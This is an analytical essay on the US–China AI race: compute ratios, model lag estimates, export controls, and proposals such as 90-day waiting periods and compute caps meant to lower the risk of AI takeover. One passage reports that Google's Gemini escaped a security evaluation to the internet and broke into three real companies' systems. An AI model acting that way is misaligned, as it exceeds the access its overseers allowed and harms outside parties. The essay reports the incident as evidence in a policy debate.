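Parrack's figure is hard to reconcile with recent history. If American labs had been doing research at nearly twice the Chinese speed, their lead should have grown by almost a month every month, but Sullivan and Bajraktari warned in October that it was narrowing. But the figure concerns a time when AI does much of the research, so the past may be a poor guide.

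The argument about AI workers is sturdier. Give the United States 9 units of compute and China 1. If China puts half of its compute into research and the United States matches that amount, then:

(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 8.5 ÷ 0.5 = 17

If one American lab matched the compute China uses to develop AI, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for running AI across its economy and, if needed, its armed forces. Several American labs would probably each want to match China, and if three did, the ratio would fall to 15 to 1. Parrack's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact ratio, because the United States only needs enough compute to run several AI systems on defence for each one China uses to attack.

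### Where the argument could fail

Parrack objects that China might pool its compute when the United States can't, that export controls might fail during a slowdown, and that the United States might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling does the most damage to the lead in models. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, estimated that the United States had 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 per cent. But Google, the American company with the most compute, had only about 15 per cent, OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent, and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. In the group's scenario, China puts two thirds of its chips behind one national project while American companies stay separate. The Chinese project would then have 10 per cent of the world's compute and the leading American one 15 to 20 per cent. The national lead of five to one shrinks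 to 1.5 or 2 to one between projects, and with Parrack's exponent the American project does research only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

On those shares, one American lab would also need 7.5 per cent of the world's compute to match half of China's 15 per cent, which is about as much as OpenAI had in total. Parrack, who starts from a wider national gap, calls the amount needed a small fraction of each lab's compute.

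*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly treats China's ability to centralise enough of its chips as the real question, despite the large American lead. It projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China, 14.3 million against 4.6 million, and the American chips are also better. But if China gave two thirds of its chips to one project, it would have only a third left to run AI for factories, offices and soldiers. Catching up in models this way would therefore put China further behind in the number of AI workers it could run.

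If export controls failed, both leads would shrink. Suppose chip sales cut the national ratio from 9 to 4 and the ratio between labs fell in the same proportion, from 3.5 to about 1.6. The research advantage would shrink from 1.9 to roughly 1.25 times. In Parrack's comparison of AI workers, the United States would have 3.5 units left against 0.5, which is still a large advantage at seven to one. But a lab that had set its pace by assuming a 3.5-fold edge would be moving too slowly. The January 2026 change to the H200 rules shows that controls can loosen quickly, and by Washington's own choice.

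An accidental loss of the lead is harder to estimate. Nobody outside the Chinese labs can see their unreleased models, so American companies might think they were six months ahead when they were only three. Theft could also erase the lead overnight. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can steal a model's weights or copy its secrets, and points out that American labs are not on track to keep out a foreign state. He considers this a reason to slow down, since that would give the labs time to improve their security.

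In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the estimate that matters is how fast China would catch up if the United States slowed. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data, and those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the like. The second kind would grow more slowly if American labs slowed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the same point in *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026, because Chinese labs would have weaker American models to copy and fewer secrets worth stealing. If copying keeps China close, a slowdown would shorten the American lead by less than the length of the slowdown, and the chip lead explains less of the gap than Alexander thought.

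### What a 90-day wait would use up

At its longest, 90 days, Amodei's proposed waiting period would use up half of a six-month lead, a quarter of a 12-month lead, or an eighth of a 24-month lead. The same rule therefore looks reckless to someone who measures the lead by comparing released models, but acceptable to someone who calculates it from chips using Alexander's conversion.

Alexander calculated that adding 2 per cent to the cost of training would cut a 10 to 1 lead to 9.8 to 1. By the same measure, a 90-day wait would cut it to between 5.6 and 7.5 to 1, a setback 14 to 29 times as large. If a company had to wait after each of two models in a row, it would lose all of a six-month lead but keep 18 months of a 24-month lead.

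These figures are the most a lab could lose by waiting, for the reason tilmanr and Schaeffer give. They also leave out any catching up afterwards. At Parrack's speeds, an American lab that lost three months would need a little over three months of full-speed research to regain them. However, the wait could be worse for the lab if it sells its new model to the public in the meantime, because Chinese labs can then begin to learn from the model's outputs before the lab itself can use the model for research.

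### Measures outside the 1 or 2 per cent

Alexander's estimate covers disclosure, testing, whistleblower protection, audits and chip tracking. It leaves out every rule meant to slow research, including waiting periods. He set pauses aside because most people who support a pause want it to bind China too. He added in a footnote that even a mutual pause might not be neutral, since China could still improve its chips under a ban on building AI.

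The measures in AI Futures Project's August paper are of another order:

- a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models;
- a rule that companies use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that they publish;
- a rule that companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago to help with AI research;
- a cap on the risk each company may run, as judged by outside assessors, of perhaps 1 per cent a month.

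They worry that AI could permanently take control from humans. To show how the cap might work, they suppose that going at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of this and that the cap could cut it to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how little of the danger the group expects undemanding measures to remove.

The lead can pay for some of this. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their compute and then move it out of research that makes models more capable. Their example company spends 64 per cent of its compute on such research. Suppose an American lab and a Chinese lab both start there, the American lab has Parrack's 3.5-fold edge, and only the American lab cuts back:

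| American lab's share of compute for capabilities research | Its research compute (Chinese lab = 1) | Its research speed (Chinese lab = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 per cent | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 15 per cent | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 per cent | 0.3 | 0.5 |

At 15 per cent, the cap that Larsen and Dean consider, the American lab would lose about five weeks of its lead over a year. At 5 per cent, the share left by the 70 and 25 per cent rules, it would lose about six months, the whole lead Sullivan described. Using the square root makes the loss under the milder cap look small, and the table ignores copying and the chance that China pools its chips. Still, the table suggests that a lead in compute can allow much stronger safety measures than the ones Alexander assessed.

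Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI research done by AI speeds up sharply, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

By October 2026 Alexander was himself discussing giving up much more of the lead for safety. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes what careful companies should do if nobody can negotiate a global pause. They would agree to stop together for as long as their joint lead lasted, use all of that time for alignment research, and release their most advanced system just before a less careful rival could overtake them. He was arguing against people who think companies have a duty to stop on their own whatever their rivals do.

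In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving replied that there is a better way for one company to stop alone. It would halt its research on more capable models, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume training if no one else followed. Unlike Alexander's plan, this doesn't need the leading companies to agree first. Trying it for three months would still use up half of a six-month lead, as a 90-day wait would.

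## The views that a chip lead is the wrong goal

Anthropic and Alexander disagree about whether the American lead in compute is big enough, but both think the goal should be to protect it. Their critics think Washington has the wrong goal. Some would sell China more chips, some say China is competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and manufacturing, and some doubt that winning a race makes anyone safer. The critics also disagree about safety. The best-known advocate of chip sales wants AI to develop as fast as possible, while the sceptics of the race want more restraint.

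### Selling chips to keep China dependent

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 Rhodium Group note on technology controls by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, describes two camps. Anthropic and many hawks want tighter controls before self-improving AI gives the front-runner a decisive lead. The other camp is Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until it announced his resignation in November 2026, and his allies. They see self-improving AI as another step in the normal course of AI, and argue that tighter controls would hasten China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute.

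At the All-In Summit in September, Huang described recursive self-improvement as a collection of reasonable engineering methods, such as training a model by trial and error or on AI-generated data. He complained that people were "weaponising" the term to suggest a technology spiralling out of control, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Huang said a company can let its models improve themselves internally because it still has to test a product before releasing it.

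Even if the methods are ordinary, AI may be improving unusually fast. In *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, Croucher (2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their rate before October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. Croucher adds that progress on public benchmarks had not clearly sped up by November and that people still supplied most of the judgement. Testing before release is also a weaker safeguard than Huang suggests, since a test can go wrong. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that Google's Gemini model unexpectedly gained internet access during a security evaluation and got into the systems of three real companies. Google said that the model stopped each time it recognised that the systems were real.

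Huang made his fullest case for selling chips in April 2026, when Patel pressed him about China in *Jensen Huang*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. Huang said that Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview on a "fairly mundane" amount of compute, which China has in abundance. Chinese chips are weaker, but China has plenty of energy and can link more chips together. He added that most advances in AI had come from algorithms, and that China has half of the world's AI researchers. He put the yearly gain from Moore's law, the steady shrinking of circuits on a chip, at about 25 per cent. A tenfold gain takes about ten years at that rate, but Huang thinks better computer science can still provide gains that large.

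On this view, withholding chips can't prevent a dangerous Chinese model, and it harms the American chip industry. Developers tune their software to the chips they use. If Chinese labs build for Nvidia's chips, their open models will run best on American hardware wherever people download them, and if they build for Huawei's, American hardware will be at a disadvantage. Huang said computing platforms are hard to replace, citing the long-lived x86 and Arm chip designs. He wants the United States to win at every layer of the industry, from energy and chips up to applications, and objects to sacrificing the chip layer for the model layer.

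Patel replied that the argument doesn't depend on a threshold above which China has "enough" compute. More compute trains a better model and runs more copies of it, and a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Being first also gave American companies time to patch the flaws Mythos had found while Anthropic held it back. Patel also doubted that sales create dependence. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China, and Chinese carmakers and phone makers flourished anyway. American labs already run their models on several companies' chips, so Chinese labs could presumably do the same.

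Beijing's behaviour is the best evidence on China's dependence on American chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April that Chinese companies supplied nearly 41 per cent of China's AI chips in 2025. Nvidia had held at least 90 per cent of that market before 2023. Chan (2026) explains in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that the American controls pushed Beijing to make self-sufficiency in chips a priority. That supports half of Huang's argument. But Beijing didn't change course when Washington relaxed the rules. Although Chinese firms ordered H200 chips in large numbers, the government made them seek approval to buy any. Chinese companies might be willing to depend on Nvidia, but their government is trying to stop them.

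Huang's case also depends on China's chips being good enough to make controls pointless, but not so good that Chinese developers would abandon Nvidia. Both could be true if developers are used to Nvidia's software and reluctant enough to switch. But Huang told Patel in the same interview that the United States had 100 times as much compute as anywhere else. That is about ten times the gap most analysts estimate, and it is hard to reconcile with his claim that China has plenty of compute. In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, Smith (2026), an economics blogger, concluded that the controls were holding Chinese AI back. Chan agrees about the near term. Nvidia stood to profit from sales to China, and Anthropic stands to profit from the controls.

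Huang became more opposed to slowing down over the summer. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, recalls that Huang once said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. In September he told CBS News, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," and put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. He added that Nvidia would never ship an unsafe product. In an edited transcript of the All-In discussion from the Chinese site DoNews, he says that safety and leadership don't conflict, and that companies should find the causes of incidents and fix them as engineers do.

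The phrase "irrespective of anybody else" means that Huang opposes a slowdown whether or not China is catching up. His argument about chips doesn't require that position. If China can already train dangerous models, American controls delay it very little, which makes an agreement with Beijing more valuable. Huang told Patel that American and Chinese researchers should be talking and trying to agree on what not to use AI for.

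David Sacks holds part of this view. His opposition to both safety rules and tight chip controls puzzled Alexander. Rhodium reports that Sacks called Huang's resignation a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies.

### China in several races at once

Huang also said at the summit that the real contest is over who uses AI best. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that he compared it to the industrial revolution, which he said the United States won by applying the discoveries of two Europeans, Maxwell and Ampère. Chan starts from a similar idea but would keep the export controls.

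Chan accepts the American advantage in compute. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If everything came down to compute and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, "the United States would hold the decisive advantage". But Beijing's main aim, Chan says, is to use AI to strengthen the rest of the economy, and Chinese companies are working hardest on three other things:

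- **Efficiency.** Chinese labs build models that use only some of their parameters for each word, and they store those parameters in less precise formats. Both methods get more work out of each chip.
- **Adoption.** They publish their models' weights, and developers around the world build on them.
- **Physical industry.** China can use its supply chains for electric cars, phones and batteries to make robots. Unitree, one Chinese company, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

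These contests can have different winners. The United States could have the best model while China has cheaper models and more robots at work. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) adds that America's spending on data centres could crowd out the rest of its economy, which would make the pursuit of AGI a single huge bet.

It is hard to tell how far China's focus on these races was a choice. Chan and the Brookings commentary both say that a shortage of chips and money pushed Chinese firms towards efficiency, and the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. So China's focus is weak evidence that the best model matters less, since it may show only that China lacks the chips and money to compete for it. Croucher's point about automated research also applies to these races, because if AI systems can do research, a country with far more chips could put them to work on cheaper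 models and better robots. It would still need factories to build the robots, and Chan expects American firms to struggle to match China's scale.

Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, goes further than Chan. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), he argues against the idea that the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting strategic advantage. That idea assumes that AI has a finish line, that denying China chips keeps its models behind, and that one winner takes everything. Graylin answers that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank to two or three months while Washington tightened its chip controls, and that the leading model changes almost monthly.

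Graylin also doubts that a better model quickly makes a stronger army. American accreditation for the most sensitive military uses can take more than a year. According to reports that Graylin cites, planners of the recent operations against Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was then 20 months old. If so, a six-month lead in the laboratory made no difference to that campaign. But a government could speed up accreditation in an emergency, and tools for finding software flaws may need less integration than battle planning.

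To explain the mistake, Graylin uses the stag hunt, a game from game theory. Two hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, which feeds both for a month. Either can catch a hare alone, which is food for a week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If p is the chance that the other hunter joins in, and a month is four weeks, the stag is worth pursuing only when:

4p > 1, so p > 1/4

Graylin says that the United States is pursuing superintelligence by itself, while China collects smaller gains by putting AI to work in factories and hospitals. Graylin wants both countries to concentrate on these smaller gains now and pursue superintelligence together later, once they know how to manage the danger.

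The stag hunt assumes that nobody can catch the stag alone, but Graylin's opponents disagree. Anthropic thinks that one country could build such a system alone and gain enormously from it. If that is right, the stag hunt is the wrong game. Graylin allows that security looks more like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. Cooperation lasts only if each side can see what the other did. Graylin thinks they can, but outsiders can't see the unreleased models in Chinese or American labs.

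Graylin and Chan both favour more safety work than Washington now requires. Graylin says that sensible rules would not slow American companies down, and wants export controls limited to military uses and weapons of mass destruction, along with regular safety talks with Beijing. Chan wants common safety protocols, partly because a criminal could split a task between American and Chinese models so that no single company notices the pattern. Neither asks for a slowdown at the frontier. But if their premises are right, a 90-day wait for a new model would do little harm, because factories and hospitals could keep adopting existing models.

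### What winning would buy

Some in Washington see the race as a reason to avoid safety rules. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Transformer quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued against AI safety regulation because he considered China winning global dominance the greatest risk.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight would remove, so a country should win first and regulate later. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts the goal of national security and asks whether the sacrifice achieves it. Three things would have to be true:

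1. A burst of speed produces a lead that rivals can't quickly erase.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
3. Being first brings more security than hurried, lightly governed AI takes away.

Abiri argues against the first using scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and by 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much compute. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Part of that narrowing comes from the test itself, because scores bunch together once the best models answer most of the questions. More than a year later, Chan still put Chinese models several months or more behind. Any single advantage seems to vanish in months, but American companies have kept producing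 new ones.

The second premise is also doubtful when applied to ordinary rules. Alexander, who believes in the compute lead, estimated that testing and disclosure would add 1 or 2 per cent to costs. Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, though much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation. Neither argument applies to a waiting period or a cap on research.

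Abiri thinks the third premise fails at every stage. In the near term, deregulation weakens defences against cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. Later it makes biological weapons easier to build, and in the long run it leaves people with AI that they can't control. Some safeguards would work no matter who built the model. For example, companies that make DNA to order could check for dangerous sequences, which would hinder terrorists whether they used a Chinese or an American model. Abiri argues that China has made a milder version of the same sacrifice. In 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license generative AI services before launch, but kept its security assessments and content controls.

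Abiri concedes that the sacrifice could be rational if even a year of superiority were decisive. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner believe something close to that, but unlike Cruz, they want the lead partly because it would allow more caution. Abiri's argument is therefore strongest against people who would use the lead to avoid rules, and weaker against Amodei's plan to use it for safety.

Bauschard asks Amodei what a country would be leading in. A country can lead in cyberattack, cyber defence, robotics, scientific discovery or the use of AI in its institutions, and no country need lead in all of them. Bauschard would call an advantage strategic only if it lets one side do something specific that the other can't counter. He wants to know whether it works outside a benchmark, whether a country can deploy it at scale, and whether it will last beyond the next model release.

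Mythos Preview passes some of these tests, since the flaws it found were real and defenders had time to fix them, but it does badly on durability. Graylin reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, did just as well on new benchmarks of this work. A lead of a few weeks can therefore help defenders if developers use it for that purpose. This is a much smaller claim than Amodei's, which is that China could dominate democracies militarily.

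Bauschard also worries that a large American lead could cause a war. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Even if Washington saw its lead as a safety margin, Beijing might think it was running out of time to act. But if Chan is right that Chinese leaders care more about factories than about AGI, an American lead in AGI should alarm them less. The danger depends on what they believe at the time, which no outsider knows.

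Bauschard doesn't want the United States to stop building AI in the hope that its rivals will stop too, which he considers reckless, and he wants American defences to keep up with Chinese capabilities. But he rejects using the need to beat China as a reason to hurry towards unsafe systems. To keep up, however, the United States would have to know how far China has got, and a bigger lead insures against guessing wrong.

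Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether racing benefits even the racers. The fact that companies are going fast doesn't show that it is good for them. Someone who accepts this can favour restraint without first working out how large the chip gap is. Anthropic and Parrack, by contrast, both justify caution by pointing to the lead that would allow it.

### The facts in dispute

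The people who put compute first and their critics give different answers to these questions, which evidence could at least partly settle:

| Question | Views that put compute first | Views that do not |
|---|---|---|
| How long can a lead in models last? | Anthropic: 12 to 24 months if Washington closes the loopholes. Alexander: one to two years | Abiri and Graylin: months |
| Does China already have enough compute to train dangerous models? | Anthropic: compute is what China lacks | Huang: yes |
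| Can better algorithms make up for fewer chips? | Anthropic: they multiply compute, and finding them takes compute | Huang: most advances came from algorithms. Chan: efficiency has helped Chinese labs stay close |
| How much do Chinese labs owe to copying American models? | Anthropic: it is a main reason they stay close | Chan: only part of their progress |
| Do export controls strengthen China's chip industry? | Anthropic: Huawei makes a tiny and shrinking fraction of what Nvidia does | Huang: yes. Chan: they slow China's AI now and may speed up its chipmaking later |
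| Does automated research turn a small lead into a lasting one? | Anthropic: yes, because the gains compound | Huang: no, it is ordinary engineering |
| What makes a country stronger? | Anthropic: above all the best models. Parrack: the number of AI workers it can run | Chan and Graylin: wide use of AI. Bauschard: specific capabilities, backed by industry |
| How would Beijing react to a large American lead? | Anthropic: it would have more reason to negotiate | Bauschard: it might strike before the lead became permanent |

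## How large the chip gap is and how far Chinese models trail

Most of these disputes depend on two quantities, the ratio of American to Chinese compute and how many months China's best models trail. Published figures for the ratio range from 3 to 1 to more than 100 to 1, and those for the lag range from two to fourteen months. Much of the spread exists because analysts use the same term for different things.

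### Counting chips

The simplest measure of the chip gap is each country's stock, meaning all the AI chips it has, regardless of when it got them. In 2025 a RAND commentary put the US share of total capacity at 77 per cent and China's at 12 per cent, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. These shares include chips for every use, from research to running finished models. The commentary also puts the American advantage at roughly ten times, without reconciling the two figures.

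Epoch AI's survey of large AI clusters, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the US share of computing power at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, or 5 to 1. The statistics website *US vs China* also uses Epoch AI's data, but lists the equivalent of 850,000 H100 chips for the United States and 110,000 for China, or 7.7 to 1. According to the site, these records cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance. They may miss more in China than in the United States. CSIS expects Beijing to conceal large clusters, perhaps at sites that already use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters.

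CSIS's forecast for the end of 2025 gives the lowest ratio, 3.1 to 1, because it counts chips without adjusting for how powerful they are. About 2.7 million of the Chinese chips were Nvidia chips weakened to satisfy the export rules, and the other 1.9 million came from Chinese production, so the gap in computing power is wider than 3 to 1. However, CSIS left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would narrow the gap.

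Counting chips by location doesn't show who is renting them. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition* that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were on American soil in May 2025. That method counts a chip in Malaysia as Malaysian, even if a Chinese lab rents it. Parekh, summarising a report in The Information, writes that the Chinese lab Moonshot AI got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that these data centres played a vital role in training its Kimi K3 model. Smuggled chips are just as hard to assign to a country. RAND wrote in 2025 that smuggling estimates typically ran to tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI's later figure is far higher.

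Other analysts compare what each side adds in a year. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group report, that American AI companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. For AI chips alone, AI Futures Project cites public reports that put the 2025 ratio at around four. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. In a piece for the Hudson Institute, David Feith uses IFP's estimates to put Huawei's production at 1 to 2 per cent of all American production.

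| Source | US to China | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 3.1 to 1 | Installed chips at the end of 2025 (forecast), by number; no smuggled or rented chips |
| AI Futures Project | About 4 to 1 | Companies' spending on AI chips in 2025 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 5 to 1 | Installed chips in known clusters in 2025; rented chips count for the host country |
| RAND | 6.4 to 1 | Installed chips for all uses, 2025; no separate figure for rented or smuggled ones |
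| Parrack | 9 to 1 | Each country's total compute, 2026 |
| Goujon and colleagues | 10 to 1 | Companies' spending on data centres in 2025 |
| Study cited by Anthropic | 11 to 1 | Compute each side could use if Washington tightened its rules |
| Epoch AI | More than 25 to 1 | New chips in 2026, Nvidia against Huawei |
| Feith, from IFP | 43 to 1 up to 111 to 1 | New chips in 2026, all American production against Huawei |

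The rows with ratios between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 are the most relevant to what Chinese labs can use today. The ratios for new chips are much higher partly because they leave out foreign chips, which supplied more than half of CSIS's Chinese total. They suggest where the ratio of total stocks is heading, though that ratio changes slowly. If the United States has 6 units and China has 1, and in one year the United States adds 6 more while China adds a tenth of that, the stocks become 12 and 1.6, and the ratio rises only from 6 to 7.5.

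### Measuring the lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. According to Goujon and colleagues, American developers have built every model that set a new high on it since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by 3 to 14 months. The newest estimate is near the short end of that range. In October 2026, DeepSeek researchers put the lag at about three to six months in internal discussions, which Parekh relays from The Information.

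Other sources give the gap in test scores on a given date. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service. In October, the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.

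| Source | Estimate | How measured |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, in Goujon and colleagues | 3 to 14 months since 2023 | Composite of more than 50 benchmarks |
| Chan, 2026 | Several months or more | Judgement across industry benchmarks |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | At least several months | Outside estimates, which it calls uncertain |
| Graylin, 2026 | 2 to 3 months, down from 12 to 14 | No method given |
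| DeepSeek researchers, October 2026 | About 3 to 6 months | Internal estimate |
| Stanford AI Index 2026, on *US vs China* | 2.7 percentage points | Scores of the top models, March 2026 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | 6 per cent in June 2026, 9 per cent in May, 10 to 15 per cent on average over the previous year | Model performance |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Around 3 per cent | Model performance |

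### What a benchmark gap measures and misses

Converting a gap in scores into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. A six-point gap equals six months of progress if the best American score rises by one point a month, but two months if it rises by three.

*US vs China* compares Stanford's 2.7-point gap with one of 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023, but the two figures may come from different tests. Abiri gives 17.5 points as the gap on the MMLU knowledge test, whereas the site attributes its new figure partly to votes on Chatbot Arena. According to Abiri, the Arena gap had already fallen to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. If the 2.7 is also an Arena figure, the gap there has grown slightly since then.

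Chinese models can fall further behind in capability even if their lag in months holds steady or shortens a little. If American models in general were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, as METR estimated for Anthropic's, a six-month lag today would represent as much progress as an eleven-month lag did before.

Test scores also reveal little about how well models do untested work. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that some Chinese labs have their engineers focus on raising test scores at the expense of usefulness, and that the American lead in coding agents is large and doesn't appear to be closing. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also found that the widest gaps between DeepSeek's V3.1 and American models were in software engineering and cyberattack tasks, where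 the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of them.

The choice of measure even affects who has led. Gradient Flow says the overall lead has changed hands more than once since early 2025, while on Epoch's index it never has. Goujon and colleagues reproduce a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the summer of 2026, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

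Rankings of public models leave out the ones that companies hold back, so they understated the American lead in finding software flaws while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to its partners. Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese security company 360, called the situation "one-way transparency", because Americans could find flaws in Chinese systems that Chinese defenders couldn't yet see. A few months' lag is a serious problem for those defenders, even if ordinary users would hardly notice it.

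### Why a large chip gap goes with a short lag

The US has had 5 or 10 times as much compute as China, but Chinese models have so far trailed by only months. Chips may matter less than Washington believes. Goujon and colleagues found that the gap between the two countries' models narrowed even as American companies went from spending five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres to ten times as much. Bloomberg Intelligence credits Chinese labs with a leaner approach than the American one. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, reports that federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also credit efficiency for Chinese progress.

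Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because spending on a data centre takes time to produce a model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American project takes about 24 months from approval to running its first chips, so some of the money companies spent in 2025 will not affect any model before 2027. Also, a Chinese lab that stays close to American labs by renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia has not shown that it can do without those chips.

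The people who run Chinese labs seem to believe that chips matter. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors in May that China's gap with the United States lies mainly in compute. He said the largest American models already had 800 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses for each word it produces, while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions. He also blamed the chip shortage for the talent gap, because labs that can run few experiments train few good researchers. Liang had a reason to present his problem to investors as one that money could solve, but leading developers at Alibaba and Zhipu AI, another Chinese lab, also named the lack of compute as a key cause of the gap.

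CSIS argues instead that China needs only enough chips for one large training run to match the best American model, even if its total is far smaller than America's. GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs in 2023, and the largest American runs CSIS described used about 100,000, roughly 2 per cent of the chips it counted in China. RAND compares a country's compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products or sell them everywhere. If so, the chip gap would limit how many good labs a country has and how many customers they can serve, but would hardly affect its best model.

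The argument explains a lot, but it leaves out the compute needed to learn how to do the run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that most of a lab's compute goes to experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two of the smaller Chinese labs, spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as those two labs combined. A lab could therefore have enough chips for the final run but too few for the experiments that show which run is worth doing.

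Whether anyone in China can pool the country's chips also matters. AI Futures Project warned that China could catch up this way, based on an estimate that Google holds about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put Google's share at roughly a quarter. If they are right, Google alone has about twice RAND's figure for all of China, and China couldn't match it even by pooling all its chips, although Google doesn't use all of its own to build models.

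The number of chips needed to train a leading model also keeps rising. RAND estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. CSIS expects a single leading model to need millions of GPUs by 2030. At RAND's ratio, matching one million B200s would take 3 million 910Cs, about two thirds of all the AI chips CSIS counted in China. CSIS expects that a mix of smuggled, weakened and domestic chips will no longer be enough at that scale. If Liang is right about the 800 billion parameters, Chinese labs may already be reaching that limit on the largest models.

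Epoch AI's weak guess is that the lag hasn't changed much because the compute gap hasn't either. It estimates that the difference in training compute between the best American and Chinese models has grown, but not dramatically, and data on the labs' total compute are scarce. The comparison is also noisy because some models trained with a lot of compute, such as xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, were probably inefficient for their size.

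This fits the formula used earlier to turn ratios into months. A constant ratio gives a constant lag, and each doubling of the ratio adds:

ln 2 ÷ ln g years

Here g is the factor by which China's effective compute grows each year. Doubling the compute ratio between the leading labs adds 3.6 months to the lag if g is 10 and 7.2 months if g is 3.2. That would raise the DeepSeek researchers' estimate of three to six months to roughly 7 to 13.

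Epoch AI's account explains why the lag has been steady, but not why it is shorter than Alexander's conversion implies. Copying, or the smaller gap between individual labs, would still have to explain that. So Epoch AI's account is compatible with the critical-mass argument, and together they fit the record better than the idea that chips hardly matter.

### What would tell the explanations apart

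The best test would track, every few months, how far Chinese models lag on a single index and how large the biggest training runs are on each side. If chips matter little, the lag should stay at three to six months however far the American runs pull ahead. On Epoch AI's account, it should lengthen gradually, by about four to seven months each time the ratio of American to Chinese run size doubles. If CSIS is right, the lag should barely change until American runs outgrow what any one Chinese lab can assemble, and then lengthen abruptly. Until then, the total number of chips in each country would predict little about the lag.

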